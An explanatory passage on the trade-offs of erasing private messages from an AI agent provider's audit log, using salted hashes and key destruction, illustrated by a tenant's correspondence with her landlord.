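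Destroying a key has limits too. Nobody can prove that every copy of the key is gone, so the landlord would have to trust the provider or an auditor. His words may also appear in Ana's reply, the forwarded thread and the agent's summary. The provider would have to find and erase those passages, along with any copies at the company that supplies the model.

### What evidence disappears with the text

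How much the log can still prove depends on what the provider keeps. Suppose a dispute over the landlord's original email begins after its erasure, and he produces his own copy:

| What the provider still has | Could someone with these records recover a short message? | Could the log confirm the landlord's copy? |
|---|---|---|
| The text, the salt and the hash | Yes, by reading it | Yes |
| An unsalted hash | Yes, by guessing | Yes |
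| A salted hash and its salt | Yes, by guessing | Yes |
| A salted hash without its salt | No | No |

Only the last option properly protects short messages, but it also removes the means of checking the landlord's copy. This is unavoidable because anyone who can confirm the right text can also test guesses. Ana could still check the landlord's copy if she had saved the salt on her phone, but then the erasure would be less complete.

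After a full erasure, the log can still show that an entry existed by the time of a checkpoint, where it stood in the sequence, and any fields that remain readable, but not what the landlord wrote. If the agent explained the forwarding by saying "your landlord said the agency is handling the paperwork", Ana could no longer use the log to check that claim. If the provider also erased her reply, the log might still show that she had approved a message, but not its wording.

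A provider could also use erasure to destroy evidence against itself, so the entry that records an erasure should state who asked for it and why, without repeating the private content. The provider should tell Ana before it destroys a key to her correspondence, so that she can save a copy or ask it to wait if she needs the text for a claim.
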